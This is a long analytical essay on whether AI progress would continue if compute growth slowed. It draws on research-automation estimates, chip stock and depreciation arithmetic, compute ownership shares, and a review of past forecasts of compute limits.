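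In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the research equation, giving people about two-thirds of the weight and experiments one-third. With OpenAI's staff growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent, instead of 50. Including people barely changes the result because their number grows slowly. For the loop to make a large difference, the number of AI researchers would have to grow much faster, which is possible.

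Using the same weights, suppose that compute growth falls from 3.55 to 1.4 times a year. The logarithmic rate falls by 0.93, and the loss to training and experiments together is:

(1 + 0.95 × 0.33) × 0.93 ≈ 1.22

Each unit of growth in research labour adds 0.95 × 0.67, or 0.64. Making up the loss therefore takes 1.22 ÷ 0.64 = 1.9 extra units, or 6.8-fold growth a year on top of the existing 1.6-fold. Research labour would have to grow about 11-fold every year to keep the horizon on its old trend. No company could hire that fast, but one might manage the equivalent for a while with AI agents that became cheaper and more capable.

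For progress to accelerate on frozen compute, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would have to roughly triple the effective amount of research labour (2^(1/0.64) ≈ 3). Doubling efficiency might let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and each would also have to become about one and a half times as productive. That is possible, but the calculation assumes that labour can replace experiments indefinitely, and the estimates of substitution are too inconsistent to show whether it can.

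Extra labour helps less in the AI Futures Model. A hundredfold increase in coding labour only about doubles research effort, and coding alone can never raise it more than 15-fold, because programmers run out of compute for their experiments. Acceleration on fixed compute therefore depends on research taste, since an AI that chooses better experiments learns more from each one. In some simulations taste improves fast enough to sustain the acceleration, while in others the acceleration stops until more compute is available.

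### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic has started to publish figures on how much of its research AI does, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic's Claude models led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

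To produce the estimate, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. The rise since February is probably real, given its size, but the exact percentage deserves less trust because Claude models were assessing Claude's own contribution.

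The share of work that AI leads is also different from how much it speeds up research. If the 26 per cent took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Much of any larger gain has to come from tasks that people and AI do together.

METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate is that Anthropic has been progressing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, and so by itself makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

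Davidson thinks this refutes the strongest version of the bottleneck argument, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing unless compute growth speeds up too. He says compute growth did not accelerate, but that may be too simple, since OpenAI roughly tripled its compute budget in 2026, well above its earlier trend, and Anthropic's spending also rose steeply. Davidson still finds it plausible that a compute shortage will limit progress later, and thinks the question could go either way.

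METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders cannot check its reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the removed evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks.

One small experiment shows AI labour saving compute directly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, each with a randomly assigned AI assistant. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A faster training program lets the same chips do more training. But speed is easy to measure, and the task did not require anyone to decide what was worth researching.

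AI does much worse at judgment of that kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. METR (2026) also examined a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in September and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. In the AI Futures Model, rapid acceleration on fixed compute depends on taste, so these results count against it, at least for now.

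### The assumption that separates the models

| | Whitfill and colleagues | Tenfold-cut analysis | Software-driven acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What limits research | Experiment compute only | Mostly experiment compute | Research labour, which AI can supply |
| What happens to compute | Growth falls from 3.55× to 1.4× a year | Falls tenfold, then stays flat | Stays flat |
| Effect on progress | About 3.8 times slower | About 6 times slower than with the original compute frozen | Could speed up |

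The first two results look similar, but the first column describes a developer whose compute grows every year, and the second describes one that has lost most of its compute.

Whether the proportional rule holds depends mainly on whether AI labour can keep raising research effort when experiment compute cannot grow. If it can, the rule fails once AI does enough of the work. Otherwise, better AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips, and the rule would be roughly right in the long run. The recent acceleration makes the experiment-only version harder to defend, but it is weaker evidence that labour can replace compute, because AI took over more of the research while the supply of chips was still growing fast. AI researchers also run on chips, so in a slowdown they would compete with experiments for them.

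The effect of a compute slowdown also depends on when AI automates research. Lifland and colleagues, who include creators of the AI Futures Model, now expect AI to match the best human researchers during 2027. If they are right, AI would already be doing most of the research when a slowdown arrived in 2028, and progress would depend more on the strength of the software loop than on compute growth. If judgment takes several years longer to automate, human researchers would have only partial help from AI for most of the slowdown, and their progress would depend much more on how many experiments they could run.

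## What the chips already built could support

The third prediction is that AI progress would continue using computing capacity already installed or under construction. This depends on how much the stock of chips would keep growing after purchases stopped rising.

### The stock and the yearly additions

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the latest year's additions count as 1 unit, the previous year's were 0.4, the year before that 0.16, and so on, which makes the whole stock about 1.67 units. With additions held at 1 unit a year from then on, the stock would grow by 60 per cent in the first year (1 ÷ 1.67) and 38 per cent in the second (1 ÷ 2.67). If chips last five years, the stock would level off at 5 units, about three times its size when additions stopped growing.

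The table assumes that five-year life. In the middle column, companies finish two years of construction already under way and then buy nothing more.

| Years after the freeze | Additions stay flat | Flat for two years, then none | No additions at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0 |

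If no new chips were added, the stock of computing power would barely shrink for two years and then collapse. When the stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year, 84 per cent of it is less than two years old, so retirements in those first two years hardly matter. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves retirements out of its count for much the same reason.

Even the flat case implies a severe slump in spending. Because chips get cheaper, spending would have to fall by about 80 per cent over four years to keep additions of computing power flat, roughly as British railway construction did after 1847. If spending held steady instead, the stock of computing power would rise by almost 90 per cent in the first year.

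But the stock's growth still slows at once. If yearly additions stay flat, its logarithmic growth rate drops to about half the old rate in the first year and a third in the second. If capability grows in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, progress slows by as much. The installed chips make continued progress likely, but they wouldn't be enough on their own to keep up the old pace.

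### How long a chip lasts

If additions stayed flat, the stock would grow only 1.9-fold with a three-year chip life, compared with 4.8-fold with an eight-year life. If additions stopped, the stock would be gone in three years with the shorter life, but 94 per cent of it would still be running after five years with the longer one.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30 per cent of compute wears out each year. The figure comes from Titan, a supercomputer that began operating in 2012. Its 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, though replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* mentions a similar estimate for GPU lifespan, one to three years, which an unnamed Google architect gave in 2024.

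Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, argues that a GPU lasts seven to nine years. Google's cloud business shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after the model's launch, and Microsoft's cloud business retired the V100 after eight years. Chips sold later in each model's run were younger when they were retired. The failure rate usually quoted comes from Meta, which had 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Faults in the GPUs or their memory caused 220 of these, or about nine a year for every hundred chips. But Meta was counting interruptions, not chips that needed replacing, and a restart clears most memory errors. Operators of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, replaced less than 1 per cent of its A100s and H100s a year.

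That rate is based on only six replacements, and Delta's chips were lightly used. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that its A100s were busy about half the time and its H100s only a fifth of the time. It also estimates that operators of larger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity to cope with failures. The chips can probably physically last well over three years, but H100s are too new for anyone to have run them hard for eight years.

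Owners often replace chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips run trained models 4 to 5 times as fast as the H100, which can make a three-year-old chip obsolete. According to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, a chip is worth running if its output earns more than its power and cooling cost. Old chips easily met that standard in 2026. By Zeoli's figures, an A100, a chip from 2020, rented for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and cost about $0.40 an hour to run. The cloud company CoreWeave signed an A100 contract that runs into 2029. A resale market for A100s and H100s also opened, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026).

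The H100 rental market is a poor guide to prices after a crash. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) attributes the demand for H100s to a shortage of newer chips, and a crash would probably end that shortage.

But a crash would also remove a common reason for scrapping old chips. Goedecke explains that a provider short of electricity may replace working A100s with chips that do more with the same power, while one short of cash can keep serving users with the A100s. Chips would probably stay in service longest when nobody was buying new ones, so the last column of the table is too pessimistic about the later years.

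### The argument over the accounts

A company spreads the cost of a chip over its expected life, so assuming a longer life raises reported profits in the early years. Amazon depreciated its servers over three years until 2020, when it moved to four, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). 李佳 (2026) reported on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that Amazon later moved to six years and has since returned to five, while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet were still using six in June 2026. Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, called stretching these schedules "one of the most common frauds in the modern era", as quoted by Fortune (2025). He estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

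Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that old chips can still work even if the accounts are wrong or the investment was bad. If Burry is right, profits will fall and investors may pay for fewer new chips, but the existing chips will compute as fast as before.

Zeoli's main complaint is about timing. He calculates that an H100 bought for $40,000 in late 2023 and rented out 70 per cent of the time earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second, so it paid for itself in about 17 months. Chips bought just before a crash, which would make up most of the stock, would miss those early earnings.

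Even eight years is short compared with the decades that railway track and fibre stayed useful, though a data centre's building and power supply would outlast its chips. Nesov imagines a developer spending $200 billion every two years on 5 gigawatts of data centres, including $140 billion for computing hardware. Once the developer could reuse its sites and replace only the hardware, each round would cost 30 per cent less.

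### Who uses the chips now

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. The shares below assume a world total of 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
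| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |

The rest probably runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models, image generators, research in biology and robotics, and the systems that choose what people see on social media. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business.

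After a crash, the surviving developers could get some of this compute cheaply. The owner of a chip has already paid for it, so renting it out makes sense at any price above the running cost. In October 2026, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour. For one that costs $0.40 an hour to run, the rent could fall by 85 per cent before the owner would do better to switch it off, and a research group with a fixed budget could then rent almost seven times as many hours. A glut could push rents no lower than that, and they would stay well above it while paying customers competed for the chips.

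The chips would mostly stay where they are. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that operators rarely move an installed rack, and that lenders forbid CoreWeave and two similar companies from selling their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Rental contracts can change hands more easily. Anthropic got the use of about 300,000 H100-equivalents by renting Colossus 1, without anyone moving the machines. But other customers hold much of the world's compute under long contracts, and they would have to give it up or fail before anyone else could rent it.

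Cheap chips from bankrupt owners might also be scarcer than people expect. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025. Most of them have large profits from other businesses and could wait for prices to recover. Smaller cloud companies are more exposed. CoreWeave got 67 per cent of its 2025 revenue from Microsoft, though its largest customer's share fell to 40 per cent in the first half of 2026.

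Reallocation is also a one-time gain. If two of five equally large developers failed and the other three took all their chips, each survivor would have 67 per cent more compute. OpenAI's compute grew by that percentage about every four and a half months in 2024 and 2025.

### What is already on the way

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so 4 to 8 million of them were not yet running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that chips are first used half a quarter to two quarters after they are sold. Data centres would therefore still be switching on already-sold chips for up to six months after orders stopped.

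Buildings take longer, so a gigawatt data center approved just before a crash could open two years into the slump. Meta's Hyperion site is expected to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than twice what OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025. OpenAI has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

Some of the capacity in the pipeline would never arrive. The expensive equipment goes in last, so a company short of money could finish a building and leave it half empty. Capacity is most likely to arrive where companies have already paid for the chips. National Law Review reports that the hyperscalers have more than $100 billion of assets under construction, equal to only about seven weeks of their forecast spending for 2026.

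### When slower progress would show

The reader of Nesov's post who expected a delay of two or three years before slower progress became obvious gave two reasons. Developers need time to learn to use new compute, and researchers would only gradually use up the good ideas they could test on a fixed stock of chips. The reader also guessed, with low confidence, that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped at once, the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve.

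The research equation from Whitfill and colleagues provides a check on that guess. If experiment compute freezes, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency halves after 1 ÷ (β × g) years, where g is the logarithmic growth rate before the freeze and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If efficiency had been growing 3.5-fold a year, g would be 1.25. The growth rate would then halve after about ten months with a β of 1, and after nearly two years with a β of 0.42. A delay of two to three years would require a β between roughly 0.27 and 0.4, which is lower than both of those values.

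The equation leaves out the time developers need to learn to use new compute, and it assumes that experiment compute freezes immediately, although new sites would still be opening. Better algorithms alone could therefore hide a complete freeze for two to three years, but one to two years seems a safer guess. Either delay could mislead observers into thinking that compute had stopped mattering.

### More work from the same chips

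Developers could also train for longer. Nesov assumed runs of about three and a half months and expects them to lengthen once training systems change more slowly. A nine-month run on the same machines uses 2.6 times as much compute. If chips and algorithms together improved only 1.5-fold a year, the earlier formula would give a best run length of about two and a half years. Few companies would wait that long while rivals were releasing models.

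A longer training run helps the largest model but leaves fewer chips for other research. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. Some of that capacity could go into reinforcement learning, or into letting finished models work longer on each problem.

Existing models could also spread to many more users. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* finds that the cheapest suitable open-weight model costs about a fifth as much per task as a comparable closed one, and argues that demand for such models keeps older chips useful. Ornn sells data on chip rental prices, so it has an interest in that market. But the argument is sound, because a company that wants a routine task done cheaply has little need for the newest chips.

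Running costs would not stop any of this unless revenue collapsed. At $0.40 an hour each, running 16 million H100s for a year would cost about $56 billion, not much more than the $47 billion a year that Anthropic alone was taking in by May 2026. The actual cost is probably lower because newer chips do more work per unit of electricity.

Bankruptcies could do more damage. Nesov expects that a slowdown around 2029 or 2030 would leave many AI developers and cloud companies bankrupt or irrelevant. Their chips would survive, but research teams that broke up would be harder to replace, and lenders who took over data centres would want rent immediately.

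Paying users are the obvious source of that rent, but serving them takes the same chips that research needs. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. If its total compute stopped growing and serving users took 50% more, research would lose half its compute. More efficient models could reduce that loss, but a developer that had lost its investors would depend on customers for money and would probably cut experiments before turning customers away.

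## How earlier forecasts of a compute limit turned out

Several people have forecast a limit on AI's computing power, and most of the dates they gave have passed. A few forecasters were right about the trend they examined but wrong about what would follow.

### The winter Drew McDermott did not expect

The best-known prediction of an AI winter was about funding and commercial interest rather than computing power. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the worst case for the next five years that Drew McDermott of Yale described at the 1984 AAAI conference. In that scenario, Strategic Computing would collapse, Japan's government would get out of computing, every start-up would fail, big companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects because nobody would fund AI. McDermott said he did not think this very likely, "nor even a milder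 version of it".

Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that McDermott's scenario was happening "just as described" by the end of the decade. This slightly overstates the match, since Japan kept funding computer research and several of the start-ups lasted into the late 1990s or beyond. Still, the scenario was much more accurate than McDermott's own doubts about it.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, explained how the trouble might spread. He said large companies were staffing AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject, and that when the groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to senior defence officials. Customers did lose patience before DARPA did, but DARPA's cuts owed more to a deficit law and a sceptical office head than to complaints from business. DARPA's Ron Ohlander expected government money to continue because programmes are hard to start but tend to last,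 but DARPA's own AI spending was falling before the decade ended.

### A trend that had already broken

In May 2018 OpenAI published "AI and Compute", which reported that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling about every three and a half months. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long anyone could afford to continue this trend. The largest experiment, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, had probably cost about $10 million. Even with chips getting cheaper, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment, about the whole research budget of Amazon or Google, would reach its limit in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years. A government willing to spend $200 billion would reach its limit in five or six years. Much cheaper specialised chips might allow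 the trend to continue for ten years in total.

The trend had just ended when OpenAI's Greg Brockman told a congressional committee that he expected it to last another five years on existing types of hardware. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that compute doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Carey had called his dates upper limits, so the early end doesn't contradict them, but it came when companies were still spending far less than his ceiling. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, cost perhaps $5–12 million to train.

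Growth then resumed more slowly, at about fivefold a year. The largest known training run by July 2026, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. If OpenAI's original trend had continued, the largest run of mid-2025 would have used about 30,000 times as much compute as Grok 4.

Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, drew a gloomier conclusion from the same data. If compute had grown faster than people realised, each unit had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was less sustainable. He expected progress to slow fairly soon, at a level of capability that would seem underwhelming. His reasoning was sound and compute growth did slow, but capabilities still improved enormously.

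### The cost of a better image classifier

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) used 1,058 papers to estimate how much compute it took to improve results on five tasks. In one version of the analysis, the compute needed for ImageNet, a photograph-recognition test, rose with about the 14th power of performance. Reducing the error rate from 11.5 to 5 per cent would then take (11.5 ÷ 5)^14, or about 100,000 times as much compute, and cost around $100 billion on the hardware of the time. In theory the power could be as low as four, in which case the same improvement would take only 28 times as much compute.

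The extrapolation depended heavily on the choice of curve. Another curve fitted the past about as well and put the cost at $10^19, roughly 100,000 times what the world produces in a year. In an article quoted by Mind Matters (2021), Thompson and three colleagues wrote that past gains suggested a 5 per cent error rate by 2025, but that training the system would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month.

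Nobody built such a system. The best image classifier of early 2022 trained for two days on 512 of Google's AI chips, whereas a leading one from 2019 needed about 1,000 for six days. Newer chips may account for some of the difference. Thompson and colleagues had said that progress would require much more efficient methods, and image recognition methods do seem to have become much more efficient. Their broader claim, that compute would soon constrain deep learning, was wrong by years, as developers moved on to language models and kept buying chips.

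### CSET expects the field to change direction

In *AI and Compute* (2022), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser extended OpenAI's trend line. They found that the largest model would cost more than American GDP by June 2026 if the price of compute stayed constant, and by May 2027 even if a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years. By the end of 2025, a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They concluded that the trend would break well before 2026 and might already have broken, since GPT-3 was far below the line.

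That was correct, but their account of what would come next was less accurate. They expected developers to rely more on better algorithms and specialised applications, and they advised governments to attract talent rather than simply outspend rivals on compute. They also thought that data congestion between processors might be the main obstacle to larger models. One of the biggest models at the time used 4,480 GPUs, and some experts doubted that developers could spread such a model over many more. Within three years, leading systems had about 100,000 faster chips.

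Lohn and Musser described a $2 billion training run as "well within the budgetary capacity of a nation-state". Bengio and colleagues report that frontier runs already cost about $500 million and that the next generation may cost $1–10 billion. Companies, rather than nation-states, are paying for these runs.

CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI?* later repeated that growth in the largest models' computing needs was slowing. It cited a survey of more than 400 AI researchers as evidence that talent constrains most of them more than compute does. That may well be true, but few researchers train frontier models.

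### Eden's winter and the claims of a stall

In early 2023 William Eden predicted a new AI winter in a Twitter thread. He argued that AI was too unreliable for the most valuable work and that the world would probably get no more than another hundredfold increase in compute. He also argued that AI would not be very profitable, because a ChatGPT answer cost three to five times as much as a Google search.

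Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, replied to Eden in *The Prospect of an AI Winter* (2023). He thought Eden was judging AI by its newest abilities, which are always its least reliable. Two years earlier, GPT-3 had correctly sorted lists of ten numbers in at most 2 of 50 attempts, while the latest version succeeded in 5 out of 5. He also expected cheaper chips alone to close the cost gap with search in three to six years. Grunewald defined a winter as a fall of at least half in yearly global AI investment, and put the chance of one by 2030 at 5 per cent.

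The hundredfold growth that Eden allowed for is nearly used up. At Epoch AI's growth rates, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter will have risen about 90-fold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2026 (6 × 2.5³), and it is still growing. Judging by Anthropic's revenue, Eden was also wrong about demand, though the industry has not yet earned back what it has spent. Grunewald's 5 per cent forecast can't be judged until 2030. He conceded in the comments that investment could halve without causing much of a winter, and that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, might still arrive within five years of such a fall.

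Claims that scaling had stalled returned in late 2024 and 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the field had clearly reached diminishing returns, with several companies at about the same level and competing in a price war. He admitted that when he wrote his earlier essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", he had not anticipated how well OpenAI's Deep Research would work. Bengio and colleagues note that GPT-4.5 had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted, so its failure was commercial, although OpenAI's decision to withdraw it seemed to support Marcus. He was right about the competition, but Epoch's index shows no slowdown in the models' progress.

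### Cotra gets the money right

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" forecast when human-level AI would arrive. She estimated how much compute it might take to train such an AI, partly by comparison with the brain, and then how soon developers could use that much. Her median date was in the 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's 2020 assumptions with later data. She was close on how much companies would spend and how fast compute would get cheaper, which few people were at the time. She left out the growing length of training runs, which Epoch AI's *Longest training run* credits with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Her largest error was expecting algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the later estimate was 3 times.

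Together, these assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but the later figure was 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the shortfall came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra's forecast required effective compute to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second.

Cotra had said that algorithms were the part she had researched least. She relied mainly on one study, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, and she assumed slower progress than that because narrow tests are easy to optimise for. Progress turned out to be faster on harder tasks. But if much of the gain from new algorithms depends on growing scale, as the MIT experiments suggest, part of the threefold figure comes from the compute boom. The 16-month halving time in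 Cotra's source is close to the 13 months that Forethought estimates for progress at constant compute. Her slower assumption may fit a compute freeze better than it fit the years she was forecasting.

### Who misjudged what

| Forecast | Willingness to spend | Chips | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | Ceiling of $20 billion a run, still untested | Allowed for a wide range of prices | Left out |
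| Thompson and colleagues, 2020 | Too low | Costed on 2020 hardware | Too slow |
| Cotra, 2020 | About right | About right | Far too slow |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Too low | Underrated how many could work together | Thought they could not fully replace compute growth; untested |
| Eden, 2023 | Too low | Too pessimistic | Expected little without a new approach |

The pessimists' most common mistake was underestimating how much AI companies would spend. Lohn and Musser compared training costs with those of the search for the Higgs boson and the Apollo programme, which governments paid for without expecting to sell anything. AI companies could sell access to their models, and each successful model helped them raise money for the next.

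Chips were a smaller problem, although many people worried about them. At the end of 2019, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 58 per cent chance that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, would end by 2025. By March 2023, Grunewald thought a chance of a few per cent was more reasonable.

### Why the false alarms prove little

All these forecasters reasoned correctly that if the cost of a training run grows faster than the money available, it must eventually catch up. They misjudged how much room was left and how developers would respond. In 2018, Carey estimated that a company could spend at most 2,000 times the cost of the largest experiment. That room has lasted eight years instead of about four because growth slowed, so a slowdown partly postpones the limit that causes it.

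Training compute has less room to grow now. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which is 100 to 1,000 times the cost of a next-generation training run. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have been growing about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, in four to six years a single run would cost as much as all current annual AI capital spending. Developers have also used up some of the ways they kept compute growing on trend, such as training for longer and taking a larger share of the world's chips.

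The warnings were also not independent. Lohn and Musser thanked Thompson for feedback, and Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* cites Carey as well as Lohn and Musser for the view that compute can't outpace Moore's law by a wide margin for many years. Because several of the forecasts relied on the same argument, their failures count as closer to one than to five. Those failures are a good reason to distrust precise dates, including those in newer work such as Nesov's calculation and Epoch's forecast of longer lead times.

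### What forecasters expect now

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects progress to taper if AI has not transformed the economy by about 2030. He said in a debate that the largest training run of 2020 cost perhaps $5 million, and that costs then rose by two and a half orders of magnitude in five years. Another rise of that size would mean a $500 billion run in 2030, which he thought technology companies could not afford. That is about two-fifths of what analysts expect all five hyperscalers combined to spend that year. Kokotajlo said the result would be "a bit of an AI winter", or at least a slower pace, with human-level AI possibly a long way off. The slower pace would count as a plateau under the definitions used here.

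The money may last somewhat longer than he thinks. Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive known training run has risen only about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, or roughly doubled each year. Companies now publish so little about their models that the true figure could be much higher.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is technically possible for compute, data and algorithms to all keep growing exponentially until around 2030, but they are less sure about investment. Epoch AI has estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP will be technically feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and training compute would reach that level by early 2029 if it grew fivefold a year from mid-2025.

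Expert surveys have mostly covered AI capabilities rather than compute. In a Forecasting Research Institute study cited by Bengio and colleagues, experts gave even odds that AI would score 55 per cent by 2027, and 75 per cent by 2030, on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics test. In September 2026 QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the test's hardest tier. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20 per cent that six years of AI progress would soon fit into two, and generalists with strong forecasting records gave 8 per cent. The FrontierMath forecasts are another case of experts expecting AI to improve too slowly, which is a reason to give somewhat less weight to their doubts about acceleration.

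### More time for safety work, and less money

A slowdown would give people working on AI safety more time before the most dangerous systems arrive. Grunewald wrote that he would be relieved by an AI winter, even though he would probably lose his job, because the world seemed unprepared for transformative AI.

AI safety would have fewer resources during that time. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has pointed out that much of AI safety donors' wealth rises and falls with AI shares. A crash would therefore cut funding just as the public decided that the people warning about AI had fallen for a bubble. New laws would be harder to pass for some years. Meanwhile, many of the leading developers, which set out to build human-level AI, would keep trying on smaller budgets.

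Whether the extra time is worth the loss depends partly on the kind of slowdown. In a plateau, researchers would still have capable models to study, and companies would still have customers who cared about reliability. A financial crash could cut off donations while the chips keep running.

Forecasters can avoid some of the damage to their credibility. One who has promised human-level AI by 2030 will look foolish if it doesn't appear, whereas Kokotajlo has already said what he expects in that case. Astral Codex Ten also warns against treating a failed forecast as proof that there is nothing to worry about. Cotra's median, for example, was probably wrong because it was too late.
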